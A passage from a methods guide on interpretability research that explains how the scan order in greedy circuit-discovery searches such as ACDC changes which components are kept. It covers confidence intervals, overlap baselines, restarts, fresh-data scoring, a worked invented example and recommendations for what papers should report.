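Twenty runs still give only a rough estimate. If a component stays in 10 of 20 circuits, its true frequency could be from 27% to 73%, at 95% confidence. One that stays in all 20 could have a true frequency as low as 86%. To show that a component belongs in the "above 90%" band, a researcher needs at least 29 runs that all keep it. With thousands of edges, some will also stay in all 20 circuits by luck, including about 12 of every 100 whose true frequency is 90%.

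### Comparing the overlap with chance

Average pairwise overlap is a useful summary, but it needs a baseline. Two random circuits of k edges, drawn from E edges, share k²/E edges on average. Their union has about 2k − k²/E, so their overlap is about

k / (2E − k).

Mahale uses this formula with k = 200 and E = 32,491, which gives 0.003. (This count of GPT-2 small's edges leaves out the 432 that join queries, keys and values to their own heads.)

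Circuits can easily overlap more than they would by chance. Those in Mahale's study overlapped by 0.14 on average, about 45 times as much as chance. Most pairs still had little in common, partly because the circuits differed so much in size, so it is best to compare circuits of similar size.

Twenty runs make 190 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, since each run appears in 19 of them. To estimate the uncertainty, Mahale resamples whole analyses instead of pairs. The same approach works for orders, though not with very few runs. Mahale found that it gave unusable intervals for groups of two to five.

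### Starting somewhere else

For best-improvement search, it is more informative to change the starting point or force a different first choice than to shuffle the list.

In the earlier three-feature example, forward selection never finds the perfect pair, however the features are shuffled. If the researcher forces it to start with x₁, it adds x₂ next and finds that pair. Trying each feature as the first choice takes only three runs.

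A deletion loop normally starts with the full network. To vary the start, a researcher can first remove a random group of components, check that the network still passes, and run the loop from there. Prompt optimizers can start from different instructions, and red-teaming loops from different example prompts. The researcher should either keep the random seed fixed across starts or run several seeds from each start and compare the averages.

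Restarts also use more computation. If five restarts beat one run, the gain might have come from the extra tests, so the single run needs five times as long for the comparison to be fair.

### Retrying removals

After a deletion loop finishes, the researcher can retest the surviving components one at a time to find any that have become removable, and in pairs to find any whose effects cancel out. An ACDC circuit of 353 edges, the average size in the shuffle experiment, has 62,128 pairs, so testing every pair takes about twice as many tests as the original scan.

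With ACDC, the retry needs a limit on the total error. ACDC usually limits only the error added at each step, so every extra pass could add a little more error to the circuit.

Swapping edges tests more directly whether parts are interchangeable. The researcher puts back one removed edge, takes out one that stayed, and checks whether the circuit still passes. A 353-edge circuit in GPT-2 small allows more than 11 million swaps, but limiting them to the 434 edges that varied with the order in the shuffle test leaves about 46,000.

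None of these tests will find a group of three or more components that can only be removed together. They also examine only circuits close to the one the search has already found.

### Small subproblems and lower bounds

Testing every subset removes the need for a search, but it is practical only for small problems. At 1,000 tests a second, it would take 17 minutes to test the million or so subsets of 20 components, and 12 days to test the billion or so subsets of 30.

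The radar model in *LAWFUL* has only 18 components and 3.2 million parameters, so testing all 262,144 subsets is probably feasible. That would show whether its nine-component circuit is the smallest. *LAWFUL* claims only that no single component added at the last threshold can be removed.

In a larger network, the researcher can use the shuffle test to choose the subproblem. They keep every component that stayed in all the runs, leave out those that stayed in none, and test every combination of the rest if there are few enough. The answer holds only for that choice of fixed components.

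If enumeration is too slow and the test is monotonic, the hitting-set method described earlier can give a minimum size to compare with the greedy circuit's size.

### Scoring the chosen result on fresh data

The best result from many orders may have scored well partly by chance, as may the best of many prompts. If 20 circuits are equally good and their measured scores differ only through independent errors, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations too high. For circuits with 90% accuracy on 500 prompts, that is 2.5 percentage points. Scoring all the circuits on the same prompts reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

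The remedy is to score the chosen circuit once on examples not used in the search or the choice. Scoring the circuit from the default order on the same examples shows whether trying more orders brought a real gain.

### An invented example

Suppose a network has 12 components, and a deletion loop may raise the error by at most 0.05 in total. A researcher runs the loop in 20 random orders. Every run returns a circuit with four components and an error of 0.04, but the runs produce six different circuits.

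| Component | Runs that kept it | Error from removing it alone, search prompts | Same, fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| F | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| G | 7 | 0.02 | 0 |
| H to L | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are clearly necessary. Removing C or D alone seems to have as little effect as removing any one of H to L, but every circuit contains exactly one of C and D. If each had an independent 50% chance of staying, the probability of this happening in all 20 runs would be about one in a million. Every circuit also contains exactly one of E, F and G.

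The two groups look alike in the shuffle test, so the researcher removes each whole group from the full network. Removing C and D together raises the error by 0.30, although their separate effects add up to zero, so each compensates when only the other is removed. Removing E, F and G together raises the error by 0.06, which is the sum of their separate effects, so these three don't compensate for one another. Each has a small effect, and only two can be removed without exceeding the limit of 0.05.

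Changing the limit confirms this. The loop removes E, F and G at 0.07 and keeps all three at 0.01, so the order no longer affects them. The choice between C and D still depends on the order at both limits.

The researcher then uses fresh prompts to separate weak contributions from noise. E and F still matter slightly, but G no longer has an effect, so its earlier effect was probably an accident of the search prompts. A, B and C alone now have an error of 0.04, which is within the limit. But the researcher used the fresh prompts to help choose this smaller circuit, so needs another set to score it.

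With 12 components, the researcher can also test all 4,096 subsets. On the search prompts, 672 of them pass, and only the six circuits from the shuffles contain no smaller circuit that passes. Twenty shuffles had about a 15% chance of missing at least one of the six. Finding the lower bound on circuit size takes 298 tests of single components, pairs and triples. These tests show that, on those prompts, a passing circuit must contain A, B, at least one of C and D, and at least one of E, F and G, so it needs at least four components.

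The researcher can conclude that the network needs A, B and at least one of C and D, and that E and F contribute slightly. A single run that kept C and G would have made D look irrelevant and G look more important than E and F.

### What to conclude from agreement or disagreement

**If every order tested gives the same result**, the result is stable for that kind of order. When 20 orders give the same result, up to 14% of orders could still give a different one, at 95% confidence. The circuit can also still be large or contain parts that aren't useful, as the exclusive-or network showed.

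**If they disagree but the results are equally good**, there are several acceptable answers, and a claim about the network should hold for all of them. A useful next test is to run only the components that all the circuits share. Chen and colleagues first drop any shared edge that is not on a path from input to output, since the shared edges may not connect. If the shared part fails, as A and B would in the invented example, the components that differ between circuits include something the network needs.

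Researchers can also test a practical conclusion on the whole set of circuits. Żukowska and colleagues used circuits to protect an image model from typographic attacks, in which words written on a picture mislead the model. They averaged the results over 20 circuits. When the attack used the word "orange" in large text, the defence raised accuracy from 25.8% to 50.6% at a strength that cut successful attacks by 90%. An average can hide a circuit that fails, so the worst result should be reported as well.

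**If the results disagree and some are better**, the search sometimes gets stuck, and the score of a single run depends partly on luck. The researcher can use the best result after rescoring it, but should report the whole range. When comparing two tools, the researcher should run both with the same number of orders. In red-teaming, it makes sense to pool the confirmed successes from every order, because one is enough to establish a weakness.

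Testers need to define "equally good" before the runs start, for example as a difference of less than one percentage point on the same fresh examples. With too few examples, a real difference can look like a tie.

### What a paper should report

No published tool seems to carry out all six checks, but several do some of them. The code that Anani and colleagues released is the closest to a ready-made vote counter. The circuits it produces are very repeatable, with an overlap between random seeds above 0.95 even for the least stable image classes. Someone could shuffle the scan order in each run instead of deleting examples and count the votes in the same way, but the method's guarantee would not apply.

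For resampled data, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting both the average pairwise overlap and the variation in circuit error. These measures work equally well for shuffled orders.

Mahale turns the method of the 15,840 analyses into a protocol for companies that file explanations with regulators. The analyst lists the defensible settings, cites a source for each, and reports the share of analyses that support the most common statement, how often two analyses disagree, and how many produced no result. Scan order could be one of these settings. In the invented example, 11 of the 20 runs would support "the network needs C", and all 20 would support "the network needs C or D".

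For order in particular, a paper should give:

- the exact scan order, including the order of heads within a layer and of each node's inputs, since "default settings" has proved ambiguous for ACDC;
- the number of orders, how the researchers drew them, and what they held fixed;
- the keep frequency of every component that appeared at least once;
- the circuit sizes, the average pairwise overlap and the overlap expected by chance;
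- the range of scores, the rule for choosing the final result, and its score on fresh data;
- any runs that failed or that the researchers left out.

Researchers who can afford only two runs can still publish the results from the usual order and its reverse.
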